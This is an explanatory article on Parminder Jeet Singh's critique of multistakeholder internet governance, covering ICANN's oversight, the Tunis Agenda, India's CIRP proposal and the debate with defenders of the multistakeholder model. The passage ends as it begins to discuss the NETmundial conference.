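# Parminder Jeet Singh's critique of multistakeholder internet and digital governance

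## How global internet rules are made, and Singh's part in the dispute

Parminder Jeet Singh is an Indian researcher and campaigner on digital policy who for many years led IT for Change, a non-profit in Bangalore. Singh argues that the current way of making global internet rules gives large companies and a few powerful states authority that no electorate granted them. Singh instead wants governments to make international internet policy together as equals, after consulting everyone else with a stake in it.

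Singh criticizes multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts all take part in making rules or deliberating over them, in the strongest version as equals. In multilateral governance, governments make the rules together, usually through the United Nations or a treaty. Almost no one in the dispute wants a pure form of either. ICANN, the best-known multistakeholder body, has a committee of governments that advises it. The UN Committee for Internet-Related Policies (CIRP), which India proposed in 2011, would have had advisory groups for business and civil society, according to the statement reproduced in *India's Statement Proposing UN Committee for Internet-Related Policy* (Prakash, 2011). The two camps disagree over who should make the final decisions, and on which subjects.

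### Technical coordination and public policy

In *India's proposal will help take the web out of U.S. control*, Singh (2012) divided internet governance into technical governance, which largely concerns names and addresses, and wider public policy on economic, social, cultural and political questions.

Computers on the internet find each other by number, called an IP address. People use domain names instead, and the domain name system matches names to numbers using databases spread over computers around the world. The root zone file, at the top of this system, is the master list of top-level domains such as .com, .org and .in. Somebody has to keep that list consistent, hand out blocks of numbers without giving the same one out twice, and keep track of the codes that internet protocols rely on. These jobs are called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. *The Future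 of Internet Governance*, a September 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, explains them clearly. ICANN looks after the functions as a whole. Five regional registries distribute numbers in their own parts of the world, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers, writes many of the protocols.

No single body handles the public policy half. In 2012, Singh listed its subjects, including the responsibilities of search engines and social networks, e-commerce, cross-border data flows, tax, privacy and security. National governments legislate on these at home, and their competition authorities and tax offices deal with the companies as best they can. The rules across borders are patchier. In *Response to the Questionnaire of CSTD's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2016), a submission to a UN working group, Singh pointed to the OECD, whose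 members are mostly rich countries and whose committee on the digital economy drafts principles intended for worldwide use. Trade negotiators settle some questions about data. US law affects much of the world because most of the big companies are American. Singh wrote that a developing country unhappy with how one of those companies handles its citizens' data has no global forum to turn to.

This account comes from a critic, but governments had conceded much of it in 2005, when they agreed at a UN summit in Tunis that existing mechanisms did not adequately address many international policy issues.

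Singh defines public policy more narrowly than in everyday use, as directions that legitimate political authorities give to their whole society and may back with the force of the state. Under this definition, a company cannot make public policy, however many people its decisions affect, so the definition settles much of the argument in advance.

The two halves also overlap. A US pharmaceutical group runs the .pharmacy domain and decides who may register under it, which gives it some power over which online pharmacies look respectable. Eight Indian organisations, including IT for Change, used this example in a November 2016 statement that Singh attached to the submission. Entering .pharmacy in the root zone file is clerical work, but choosing who runs the domain and on what rules is not.

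### ICANN and the end of American oversight

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California non-profit. The US role in it arose from the internet's history, not from a statute. The internet grew out of a Defense Department network, and the US government at first paid for and ran much of the naming system through contractors. In 1998 it passed management to the newly created ICANN. A board of directors makes ICANN's policy with input from the companies that sell and run domain names, internet providers, trademark owners, non-commercial users and others. Governments advise ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee, which is open to all of them.

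The US Commerce Department kept some control through two agreements, both managed by its telecommunications agency, the NTIA. One was the contract under which ICANN performed the IANA functions. The other was with Verisign, the company that runs .com and maintains the root zone file. For any change to the root, ICANN therefore had to submit a request, the NTIA had to authorise it, and Verisign then made the edit.

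The Congressional Research Service called the NTIA's role in the contract "strictly clerical and administrative" and said the agency had never refused a request. It also said that many people in the internet community valued the contract as a backstop in case ICANN went bankrupt or came under the influence of a single interest. Singh wrote that ICANN's role depended on the "will and pleasure" of the US government, which could end the relationship at any time. The two descriptions are compatible, because the US government alone held this power even though it had never used it.

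In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it would hand its role to the "global Internet multistakeholder community". It also said it would reject any plan to put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in its place, which ruled out a multilateral arrangement before anyone had drafted a proposal.

Two years of drafting followed. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, and from 20 October the NTIA no longer required Verisign to seek its authorisation, as it told Congress in its *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016). ICANN now supervises the IANA functions itself, its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers carries them out, and Verisign edits the root under a contract with ICANN. The NTIA called this outcome "privatization".

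Claims that the US government authorises changes to the root, including those in Singh's 2012 article, apply only to the years before October 2016. The United States still has a seat on ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, which is open to other governments too. ICANN also remains a California corporation, subject to American courts and legislators, and Singh's objections to it have since focused on this jurisdiction.

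### What governments agreed at Tunis

Both camps appeal to the Tunis Agenda, which came out of the second meeting of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Agenda is a political declaration, not a treaty, but governments have kept reaffirming it for twenty years. Both camps rely mostly on three of its paragraphs.

Paragraph 34 defines internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes by governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles". A defender of multistakeholder governance can cite this definition because it includes all three groups in making rules, while Singh can point out that the quoted phrase allows their roles to differ.

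Paragraph 35 of the Tunis text sets out each group's role, beginning with "Policy authority for Internet-related public policy issues is the sovereign right of States". The private sector has an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society also has an important role, "especially at community level". Intergovernmental organisations help to coordinate policy, and international organisations help to develop technical standards. The list gives authority only to states, which makes it difficult to base a claim of full equality among all participants on the Tunis text.

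Paragraph 69 introduces enhanced cooperation, the process that Singh has spent years trying to have put into practice. It is meant to let governments, "on an equal footing", do their part in international public policy on the internet. It excludes day-to-day technical and operational matters, but only those that "do not impact on international public policy issues", so it still covers technical matters that affect public policy. Paragraph 70 supports this reading by saying that the cooperation should include globally applicable principles for policy questions about critical internet resources, which in practice means names, addresses and the root. Singh reads these paragraphs as keeping governments out of ICANN's daily work but not out of decisions about the principles behind it.

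Singh's opponents can also cite paragraphs that support their position. In paragraph 55 the governments recognised that existing arrangements had worked effectively, with the private sector leading day-to-day operations. In paragraph 37 they favoured a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels", though this concerned coordination among organisations. Under paragraph 71, the UN Secretary-General and "relevant organizations" are to start the process of enhanced cooperation, which involves all stakeholders, again in their respective roles.

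None of this requires a new institution. Paragraph 61 comes closest, by allowing for "a suitable framework or mechanisms, where justified". Someone could therefore fully accept Singh's reading of paragraph 69 and still argue that existing organisations can carry it out.

### Two meanings of "equal footing"

In paragraph 69 the phrase can only apply to governments, so the equality is between countries such as Ghana and the United States. Paragraph 68 confirms this by stating that all governments should have an equal role and responsibility, and that they should develop public policy in consultation with all stakeholders.

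Multistakeholder advocates also use the phrase "equal footing", but they apply it to all stakeholders rather than to governments alone. In October 2013, after revelations of mass internet surveillance, the heads of ten technical organisations, including ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, met in Uruguay. In the *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (2013), they called for ICANN to become more global, so that "all stakeholders, including all governments, participate on an equal footing". On these terms, Ghana is the equal of the United States, but also of a search company and an association of engineers. A small country might reasonably welcome equality with other states and still resent being treated as the equal of a company or an association.

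Singh accepts equality among all participants in one setting, the Internet Governance Forum. The 2016 submission describes the forum as rightly designed to be an "equal footing" structure, because its purpose is free discussion. Singh denies that a global company can have equal standing with governments in making policy.

### The Internet Governance Forum

The same Tunis text led to the creation of the forum, or IGF. Under paragraph 72, the IGF discusses public policy issues, helps separate bodies communicate, spreads good practice and identifies emerging problems. It may also make recommendations "where appropriate". Under paragraph 77, it has no oversight role, does not replace existing institutions, cannot bind anyone and takes no part in technical operations.

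The summit thus called for both a forum where everyone could talk (the IGF) and a process through which governments could make policy as equals (enhanced cooperation). Some participants in the later debate argued that the IGF was already delivering enhanced cooperation or could come to do so. Singh replied that this confuses giving advice with making policy. The summit's text supports Singh's view, since governments are unlikely to have asked for both within a few paragraphs if one were enough.

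In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December 2025, governments made the IGF a permanent UN forum but created no body for enhanced cooperation. They did reaffirm the Tunis provisions on enhanced cooperation and recall its working group. They also asked the IGF to work on a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take part. The wording on this dialogue was a compromise. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that follows these negotiations, talk of a separate governmental segment had raised worries about the forum's multistakeholder character, while developing countries complained that governments and industry in the global North increasingly shape decisions that affect them.

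### Singh's positions

Singh's best-known posts are all in the past. By 2012, Singh was executive director of IT for Change, which works on digital society from the standpoint of the global South and has consultative status with the UN. Its annual report for 2020–21 still listed Singh as one of two executive directors. The World Economic Forum's *Parminder Jeet Singh*, a profile with a 2024 copyright line, describes Singh as having held the post "till recently" and as working as a researcher on the governance of platforms, data and AI. Singh therefore left between 2021 and about 2024. Anita Gurumurthy, the other executive director in 2020–21, remains in the post.

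Singh spent years inside the multistakeholder processes under critique and helped to run some of them. By May 2012 Singh had served as special adviser to the chair of the IGF and as coordinator of the Internet Governance Caucus, a global civil society network. re:publica's *Parminder Jeet Singh*, a 2019 conference biography, lists Singh as the caucus's first elected coordinator and as a member of two UN working groups, one on improving the IGF and a later one on enhanced cooperation. Singh sat on the second as a civil society participant in December 2016.

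Singh was also a key organiser of the Just Net Coalition, a civil society network that IT for Change and others founded in Delhi in February 2014. On its page *Just Net Coalition*, IT for Change lists the network's goals as democracy, human rights and social justice on the internet.

Singh's main interventions since 2011, alone or with these organisations:

- October 2011: India proposes CIRP at the UN; Singh later gives an account of the politics in *A short history of India's CIRP proposal*.
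- May 2012: Singh defends the proposal in the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*.
- February 2014: Singh helps to organise the Just Net Coalition.
- April 2014: the coalition sends its institutional proposals to NETmundial, an internet governance conference in São Paulo.
- November 2016: IT for Change and seven other Indian groups call for ICANN to leave US jurisdiction.
- December 2016: Singh asks the UN working group on enhanced cooperation to recommend a new UN body for digital issues.
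- 2021: the coalition writes to the UN against a proposed multistakeholder body for digital governance.
- April 2023: Singh co-writes a *Hindustan Times* article, cited by the AI Now Institute, in favour of self-reliant Indian AI.

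## Singh's case for public policy made by governments

Singh's argument changed little between the *Hindu* article of May 2012 and the submission to the UN working group in December 2016, although the institutions Singh wanted changed a good deal. Singh argues that digital issues cross borders but no forum exists where all governments can deal with them as equals, so American law, the OECD and large companies set the rules by default. In Singh's view, governments should replace those defaults with policies they make together, and companies should advise them but not vote.

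### Global problems and default rules

Singh drafted the 2016 submission in the weeks after the US presidential election, when newspapers were full of reports about fake news and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had raised the idea of a code of conduct for social networks. He cited this as a random example of how fast such problems arise, and of how people in one country might manipulate an election in another. He also cited Airbnb and Uber, which operate worldwide, while the officials who regulate them work for a city or a country. A digital company can easily move its legal offices, money, software and data elsewhere.

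These examples show that national regulators struggle, some more than others. Singh also mentioned that the European Union was consulting on internet platforms and trying to stop digital companies from avoiding tax in the countries where they sell. A market as large as the EU can often act alone. The argument for a global forum is much stronger for Ghana than for Germany, and Singh made it mainly on behalf of countries in the South.

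Singh's claim that no forum exists applies only to economic and social questions. He accepted that ICANN and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, deal with technical ones. The UN has since created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in May 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations*. The Dialogue gives governments another forum for discussion, but not the decision-making body Singh wants.

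Singh argued that without such a place, the powerful make the rules anyway. He complained that OECD governments insisted most strongly at the UN that no important international internet issue needed attention, while their own digital committee kept taking up new ones. Trade negotiators filled other gaps. The United States and the EU were then arguing over whether to treat data mainly as a matter of trade or of rights. When trade talks touch on health, the World Health Organization can set its own principles against the commercial ones, but Singh pointed out that digital policy has no equivalent agency. In *Governing the global Internet* (2014), the Just Net Coalition emphasized the role of companies more. It argued that a few American firms largely decide how the internet is built, and that their design choices serve as policy in the absence of real policy.

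Singh treats delay as a loss because people who have put money and political effort into a design will resist changing it, so a stalemate at the UN favours whoever is doing the designing in the meantime. This is plausible, and it explains the impatience of Singh's writing. It shows that early designs matter, but not that governments acting together would choose better ones.

### Why companies should not have a vote

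Singh opposes giving companies a vote for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that, by definition, only governments make public policy. The second is about legitimacy, because governments are supposed to answer to citizens, while companies answer to their owners.

The definition proves little, because a search company that changes its ranking rules can hurt publishers in Kenya whether or not anyone calls the rules public policy, and someone still has to decide whether the company should have that power. The definition is also hard to reconcile with Singh's complaint that companies already set global digital policy by default. It is mainly useful for interpreting the Tunis Agenda, since governments that wanted to make "public policy" on an equal footing with one another presumably used the term much as Singh does.

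The stronger argument for government policymaking is legitimacy. In *The Delhi Declaration* (2014), the Just Net Coalition reserved the right to make internet policy for "those who legitimately and directly represent people". It opposed giving corporations any new formal political power in the name of multistakeholderism, and said that engineers lack the legitimacy to determine the internet's effects on society. It still wanted non-governmental groups to participate deeply, provided they disclosed their funding, membership and how they make decisions. In the roadmap that followed, the coalition added that states routinely limit their own sovereignty by treaty, and that national parliaments ratify those treaties before they become binding.

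This is a good argument against giving a company a vote equal to a government's, but it does not show that governments meeting at the UN would answer to anybody. Singh's proposed bodies would produce many recommendations and principles, which parliaments do not ratify. In 2016, Singh explained "democratic mechanism" as one in which all governments are on an equal footing. This equality among states would give an equal say to a government that ignores its own citizens, as defenders of multistakeholder governance often object.

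### The OECD comparison

Singh challenges Western governments by comparing CIRP with the OECD's digital economy committee. He says the OECD committee consults all stakeholders extensively and then leaves the decision to governments. CIRP would have worked in much the same way. Yet people who admired the OECD committee attacked CIRP for not being multistakeholder, which Singh called "inexplicable" in 2012.

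That October, in *Where did the mysterious CIRP come from*, Singh (2012) went further and claimed that CIRP's system of participation was better than the OECD's. Singh challenged critics to name any body that consulted outsiders better when making substantive global policy, as opposed to coordinating technical matters. Singh reported that nobody had taken up the challenge.

If the design is the same, the objection must be to something else, most likely the membership. A Western government might trust a committee of mostly rich democracies and distrust one that includes China and Iran. That position is coherent, but it favors a particular group of governments and abandons the principle that companies and civil society should decide as equals. CIRP's mandate also differed from the OECD committee's, because India included oversight of the internet's technical bodies. The comparison became more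 persuasive once Singh dropped that function.

The OECD precedent doesn't answer someone who also objects to the OECD committee. It is also a weaker precedent for what Singh was asking for by 2016, a whole agency on the scale of those for health or food.

### India's proposal for CIRP

IT for Change played a large part in CIRP's origins. By Singh's account, it first asked for a similar body at a UN meeting in New York in December 2010. It then proposed a UN committee in a background paper for a workshop in Rio de Janeiro in September 2011, where officials and activists from India, Brazil and South Africa met. On the last day, the officials conferred and produced recommendations for a new UN body. Singh says the organisers had not expected this. India took a detailed version to the General Assembly the next month. Singh thought there was no time to agree a joint text with Brazil and South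 Africa.

Under the plan that Prakash reproduced, fifty states from a fair spread of regions would meet in Geneva for two weeks a year and report to the General Assembly. Four advisory groups would meet back to back with them, one each for civil society, the private sector, technical and academic experts, and intergovernmental and international organisations. The IGF's discussions would feed into CIRP's work, and a research wing, funded mainly by domain registration fees, would supply analysis. CIRP would develop international policies, help governments negotiate treaties, promote development and human rights, settle disputes and manage crises. It would also "coordinate and oversee" the bodies responsible for the internet's technical operation, including those that set standards.

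The Internet Governance Project examined this plan carefully in *A United Nations Committee for Internet Related Policies* (2011), while others were warning of a UN takeover. The group, which is generally wary of state control, observed that governments advise at ICANN while business and civil society develop policy, and that CIRP would reverse these roles. But it found that the plan did not seek direct regulatory power. CIRP could only make recommendations, and the General Assembly would have no more authority over the internet than before. The group criticized the drafting most sharply. India's speech mentioned supervising existing internet institutions but the accompanying annex did not, which the group thought would help opponents defeat the whole proposal. Singh later acknowledged that the oversight function had drawn a lot of opposition.

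Singh defended CIRP as a body with equal representation of all countries. But it would have had fifty seats for 193 UN members, leaving roughly three quarters of governments without a seat at any one time. Rotating committees are normal UN practice, and this one would have been far more balanced than the OECD, but it would have offered a weaker form of the equality that Singh finds in paragraph 69 of the Tunis Agenda.

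Critics also objected to how the proposal was developed. Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, repeated a *Daily Mail* allegation that the Indian government had consulted only IT for Change before the Rio meeting. Singh answered that a second Indian group, the Centre for Internet and Society, attended the workshop, that the papers were public, and that IT for Change had spent years asking for a discussion that others avoided. But by Singh's own account, no Indian business or technical representatives were in Rio, possibly for lack of travel money, so participation was narrow for a proposal that promised unusually wide consultation.

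India's commitment soon weakened. Index on Censorship (2012) reported that telecommunications minister Sachin Pilot had signalled a change of position at a conference in Budapest that October. Indian civil society was also divided. The Times of India's *India for UN Body to Resolve Internet Governance Issues* reported that, at a later meeting in Geneva, Singh backed the government's position while the two other Indian groups present wanted a multistakeholder model.

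### From a committee to a UN agency

In April 2014 the Just Net Coalition sent the NETmundial conference a roadmap that divided CIRP's work between two bodies. A UN body would handle public policy. It could be a General Assembly committee or a more independent agency, and each stakeholder group would choose its own advisers through a formal process. An Internet Technical Oversight and Advisory Board would replace the US government in supervising ICANN.

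The board would have ten or fifteen members, two or three from each of five world regions. They would be technical experts with political backing at home, and regional standards bodies or the organisations that run country domains might select them. The board could review changes to the root before or after ICANN made them. Its advice to standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force would not be binding. ICANN would become an international organisation, immune from national law under an agreement with its host country, which could still be the United States.

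The policy body would also help governments negotiate a framework convention, like the one on climate change. Such a treaty sets principles and procedures first and leaves particular subjects to later agreements, which suits a field where the issues keep changing. The convention would recognise the existing roles of ICANN, the regional registries and the standards bodies, so the coalition was not trying to abolish them. For funding, the coalition looked to the fees that domain owners already pay, which it regarded as effectively a tax on internet users.

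This design is more careful than CIRP's, because specialists rather than diplomats would oversee the root. But it is still vague about the hardest parts, since the coalition offered several ways of choosing the board without settling on one and did not explain what would happen if the board rejected a change that ICANN had already made.

By December 2016 Singh thought that a committee, however well funded, could not do all the research and support that developing countries needed, and asked for a full UN agency for digital issues while keeping the plan for a framework convention. Singh argued that the UN has agencies for health and farming, yet nobody thinks it controls these areas within countries. Those agencies do research, suggest norms and help to negotiate treaties, which require consensus among the members.

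Requiring consensus addresses the fear of a UN takeover, but it also lets the United States block any rule that would constrain American companies, which would leave in place the default rules Singh objects to. The agency could still help smaller countries understand the issues and coordinate their laws, which may be the more realistic benefit.

### Why not the ITU or the IGF

Some governments would have given the job of making internet policy to the ITU. Singh was sceptical, because the ITU has a technical mandate and social policy needs a more open process with different participants. In the history of CIRP, Singh had already counted it as progress that India, Brazil and South Africa asked for a new body instead of settling for the ITU.

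The Just Net Coalition sounded friendlier to the ITU in October 2014, when the United States and its allies were trying to limit the agency's role. The coalition wanted the ITU to work on net neutrality, privacy and mass surveillance, and complained that those who would exclude it never said who should take up these subjects instead. The coalition also called for significant reform of the ITU, so its position is fairly close to Singh's. But Singh advised in 2016 that the agency should stick to technical matters, which is a smaller role than the coalition had defended.

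Singh ruled out the IGF because it only advises, but he still wanted to strengthen it. IT for Change and the Indian government both pushed for it to issue recommendations, as the Tunis text allows. When that effort failed, Singh blamed the governments and groups that praised multistakeholder governance most loudly. Prakash, who had also been in Rio, argued similarly in *The web of our strife* that the internet had forums for discussing problems but none for resolving them, and that a mechanism like CIRP might well be the best option available.

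A third suggestion was to leave each digital issue to the organisation that already covers the subject, so that health data, for example, would go to the World Health Organization. Singh replied that platforms, big data and algorithmic decisions raise common questions in every sector, and that almost every country has a digital ministry alongside its other ministries. The analogy is limited, because a national cabinet can settle a dispute between two ministries and the UN has no cabinet. The Internet Democracy Project's *The global Internet governance architecture* took a middle position, agreeing that governments sometimes need to coordinate to protect users' rights but finding all the proposals then under discussion too centralised.

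### From American oversight to American jurisdiction

In 2012 Singh defended moving US oversight of ICANN to CIRP, "exactly the same oversight, nothing more nothing less". Americans described their role as insignificant, so Singh found it strange that the same role would become sinister once other countries shared it. Singh also worried about leaving oversight with the US, because its legislators were considering an internet "kill switch" and its authorities had used the domain name system to enforce American intellectual property law abroad.

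The inconsistency was real, but India had asked for more than the American role, since it also wanted CIRP to oversee global standard-setting.

By 2016 Singh thought the oversight function should be dropped from India's proposal. Many people had read it as a breach of the Tunis rule against interfering in day-to-day technical work, and the rest of the proposal could stand without it. The US government had also given up its oversight role that October. Singh still gave the new UN agency some part in technical policy, as it would develop global principles for managing names and addresses. He also attached the 2014 roadmap, which included an oversight board, to the submission, but did not say whether a board was still needed now that there was no US oversight to replace.

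The other attachment was the November 2016 statement by eight Indian organisations, which the Just Net Coalition and the Association for Progressive Communications supported. The signatories thanked the US government for giving up its role, but objected that American jurisdiction remained, and cited disputes over three domains as evidence.

Singh had already cited the case of .xxx, a domain for pornography, in 2012. ICANN approved it over the objections of most governments, and a pornography company called Manwin then sued ICANN and the domain's operator under US competition law. Singh warned that a court might force ICANN to shut the domain down. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *An “X” on the New TLDs* reported that the court rejected ICANN's claim to be immune from competition law. But Manwin agreed to settle, according to Flaherty's *Adult Website Operator Manwin Settles '.XXX' Antitrust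 Row* (2013), and the docket in ICANN's *Manwin Licensing International v. ICM Registry, et al* ends with a dismissal on 10 May 2013. The Indian groups were still describing .xxx as under litigation more than three years later. The Internet Governance Project also noted that ICANN's founding document made liability under competition law a condition. Anyone worried about an unaccountable private monopoly might want ICANN to remain liable.

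The .africa case supports the signatories much better. The California Court of Appeal recounts it in detail in *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2021). ZA Central Registry, a South African non-profit, had the backing of the African Union Commission and apparently of all 55 African states. Its rival, DotConnectAfrica, had lost the Commission's support in 2010. ICANN rejected DotConnectAfrica's application in 2013 on the advice of its governmental committee. Arbitrators ruled that ICANN should not have accepted such advice without an explanation. ICANN then reconsidered the application and rejected it again.

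DotConnectAfrica sued in Los Angeles in January 2016, and that April a federal judge barred ICANN from handing over the domain while the case continued, ITWeb reported. The case later went back to a state court, which refused to issue similar orders in December 2016 and February 2017, according to a litigation summary by an ICANN working group.

An American judge had held up for months a decision that Africa's governments supported. However, an African organisation, DotConnectAfrica, had asked for the order, and the arbitrators had earlier frozen the domain too. ICANN eventually won because DotConnectAfrica had told the arbitrators that it could not go to court and then sued. The appeal judges did not set a general rule protecting ICANN's policy decisions. ICANN's main protection is the contractual promise not to sue that applicants for new domains make. ICANN (2017) announced that the trial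 judge thought in 2017 that this promise was probably enforceable.

In the .ir case, victims of terrorist attacks and their families tried to collect unpaid US judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea by seizing those countries' domains. In *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, Judge Henderson (2016), writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the attempt under a legal provision that protects people who do not owe the debt. Anyone who took over .ir would not have had Iran's register of websites, so users could have lost access to those sites. Other countries might also have abandoned ICANN's root for a rival one. The US government argued on ICANN's side.

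The signatories warned that another court might decide differently, and their warning had some legal basis. The court assumed, without deciding, that a country domain is property in which a state can have an interest. The provision it relied on applies to only one of the exceptions to state immunity that the families could have used, and they had lost the others by failing to argue them properly. A better-prepared plaintiff could try those, though Henderson thought they would require a stronger claim to ownership. The practical dangers of seizing a country's domain would be just as great in a later case.

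### Four ways out of US jurisdiction

The signatories proposed four options, and said that even incorporation under international law need not put governments in charge of ICANN:

- ICANN could incorporate under international law as an international body, keeping its present functions and processes.
- ICANN, its technical affiliate and the company that edits the root could each sit in a different country.
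- ICANN could adopt a bylaw under which any American interference would trigger a move abroad, with a fully equipped office already waiting there. The signatories expected the threat alone to deter US courts and agencies.
- The US government could give ICANN immunity under its International Organizations Immunities Act, as it has done for a non-profit fertiliser research centre. Private law would still apply to ICANN's contracts, and the parties could choose whose.

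Immunity would be the easiest to arrange but also the easiest to lose, because a president can withdraw it. It would probably have stopped the competition claim over .xxx, but it might not have stopped the .africa suit, which was largely about contract and fraud, the kind of private law that the signatories wanted to preserve.

Spreading the work over three countries would keep any one of them from controlling the whole process. But a change to the root has to pass through all three organisations, so courts in each country could block it. A Californian court could block the standby office option simply by ordering ICANN not to move. Incorporation under international law would give the firmest protection, but governments would have to agree to it, and they have not agreed on a mechanism for enhanced cooperation since they called for it in 2005.

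## The case for multistakeholder governance, and where the two sides part

Few of Singh's opponents are content with the present arrangements. In February 2014, two years after publishing Singh's defence of CIRP, *The Hindu* ran an attack on the same idea by Subi Chaturvedi, a member of the group that advises the IGF. In *For an unfettered internet*, Chaturvedi (2014) conceded that the United States had too much influence over internet governance and that ICANN needed reform. India had repeated its demand for a UN body in November 2013, a year after its minister seemed to back away from it, but Chaturvedi thought such a body would make things worse.

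Chaturvedi argued that the UN lacks the expertise, speed and transparency to make internet policy. Engineers and free speech campaigners work every day on issues that diplomats know only as part of a broad mandate. Only states can join the UN, so everyone else would depend on governments for permission to take part and even for visas to attend. India's plan promised advisory groups, but Chaturvedi replied that a new UN body would write its own rules and need not consult anyone.

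Chaturvedi wanted all stakeholders, including companies and civil society, to decide on an equal footing with governments. The exceptions were cyber security, child pornography, disputes over jurisdiction and "a few orphan issues", which governments should discuss and decide among themselves. Chaturvedi considered these a small part of internet governance, but Singh's list of public policy questions, which includes tax, competition and data flows, covers most of the field.

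### Klimburg, Mueller and Malcolm

Two other defenders of a non-state internet argued with each other in 2024. One of them, Alexander Klimburg of The Hague Center for Strategic Studies, argued in CircleID's *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents* that so many actors are involved in the internet that any legitimate way of governing it must include them. He said that this plurality is the source of legitimacy, and that "multistakeholder" is only the label for working with it.

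Klimburg also credits the multistakeholder approach with rescuing ICANN and similar bodies at the WSIS. After the Geneva meeting in 2003, the talks might have failed, which would have left those bodies with little international standing. A working group in which all kinds of participants sat as equals helped find the compromise adopted at Tunis. As Klimburg describes it, the compromise gave non-state actors the lead on technical matters and governments the lead on public policy.

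Singh could agree with that description. But Klimburg wants to go further than Tunis. Governments have limited but real powers inside ICANN, so he asks why companies and civil society should not have equivalent powers in public policy. He thinks the best argument for non-state leadership on the technical side is that governments alone could hardly manage such a complex system, and that the current arrangement works pretty well. This is a good reason to leave the root zone alone, but it doesn't help much with public policy questions such as who should tax a search company.

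Milton Mueller, of the Internet Governance Project, wants to drop the word "multistakeholder". Any UN agency can apply it to itself by letting outsiders speak, and Mueller thinks this obscures who makes the decisions. He considers ICANN and the regional registries special because they broke with national sovereignty and gave non-state actors the power to decide. He argues that states would have brought their territorial rivalries into a network that has to work everywhere. After twenty years of giving advice to bodies that could ignore it, he also says that participation is meaningless unless participants make the decisions or can hold the decision-makers to account. ICANN's independent review process now gives them some means of doing the latter.

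Mueller reads the Tunis Agenda as an attempt to give governments a monopoly on policymaking, and Singh's reading is similar. Both think that participation is worth little without power, but they disagree about who should have that power. Mueller's argument is strong for internet names and numbers, because rival lists of domains would be a real loss. It is weaker for privacy or competition law, which can differ from country to country without breaking the addressing system. Klimburg's practical objection to Mueller is that governments will keep negotiating about the internet whether or not its institutions take part.

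Jeremy Malcolm, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wanted to reform the model. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, proposed four requirements:

- The body hears from everyone with a significant interest in the problem, and pays for outreach where necessary.
- It balances the participants' power, so that they can agree on policies in the public interest.
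- The body and its participants can hold each other to account.
- At each stage, the body either has authority to act or has links to an institution that does.

The IGF has mostly failed the last of these. Malcolm blames companies and governments that deliberately kept it to discussion, much as Singh does.

Malcolm also rejects equal weight for all participants. Facebook should have a say on privacy standards, for instance, but its view should not override those of governments and civil society. Without safeguards, Malcolm warns, a multistakeholder process can become "an instrument of domination by the powerful". Malcolm thinks most of the critics' worries would go away if such processes only framed problems and drafted texts. Brazil made its internet rights law, the Marco Civil, this way, with open drafting followed by a vote in parliament.

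That is close to what Singh wants internationally, except that Malcolm expects the limit to loosen as multistakeholder processes prove themselves. Malcolm also relies on dissatisfied participants to leave an unfair process and so deprive it of legitimacy. This is a poor check on companies, which can leave and keep operating under the default rules.

### Governments that do not represent their people

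The most common objection to Singh's plan is that many governments are undemocratic. Chaturvedi classed the vast majority as flawed democracies, authoritarian states or dictatorships, and warned that equality among governments would help the worst of them spread censorship. Indians can challenge a bad domestic law in court, but Chaturvedi feared that if a treaty allowed blocking for "cultural sensitivity", officials could interpret the provision as they liked and Indians would have no recourse.

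The Just Net Coalition's first answer is that parliaments ratify treaties. That holds in many countries, but in India the executive ratifies them, and Parliament is involved only if a law has to change. A treaty still binds India only if its own government joins, so China outvoting India is a smaller danger than an Indian government agreeing to censorship it already wanted.

The coalition's second answer relies on human rights law. *The JNC Response to the NetMundial Outcome Document* (Just Net Coalition, 2014) cited everyone's right, under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to take part in public affairs directly or through freely chosen representatives. The coalition concluded that citizens, or representatives accountable to them, must at least be able to override public policy decisions.

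This strengthens the case against corporate votes, but it also counts against any government that its people did not freely choose. Singh's remaining argument is that even a bad government has legal duties to its people, while a company answers to its shareholders.

Non-state representation has its own problems. Karl Auerbach, an internet technologist and business owner, commented under Klimburg's article that he would count as several kinds of stakeholder at once, while most people would count as none, and he called the system oligarchy. Klimburg replied that voting is not the only source of legitimacy, and that several liberal European countries have long given organised interests a formal role. Those countries also have elected parliaments, however, which global internet governance lacks.

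The UN's record on digital rights is mixed. The General Assembly passed a resolution on online privacy in late 2013. NETmundial followed a few months later, and the coalition thought that, despite its open participation, it went no further on surveillance. In 2025 the General Assembly's members, many of them authoritarian, agreed that it is important to refrain from internet shutdowns. But governments also negotiated a UN convention on cybercrime, which began as a Russian initiative. Mueller says most human rights advocates are aghast at it, and Klimburg hoped the General Assembly would not adopt it. It has been open for signature since October 2025.

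The encouraging examples are declarations, but the worrying one is a binding treaty. Chaturvedi's objection therefore applies more strongly to the framework convention Singh wants than to a UN committee that could only make recommendations.

### NETmundial as a test

Singh and the coalition argue that open participation helps companies hide their influence, while defenders of the model say it limits that influence. The NETmundial conference, held in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014, is a good test of these claims because its organisers tried hard to make participation open.

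The conference grew out of Edward Snowden's disclosures that the US National Security Agency had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and on the country's state oil company. Rousseff protested at the UN in September 2013. The next month ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, visited her, and Brazil announced the global meeting.

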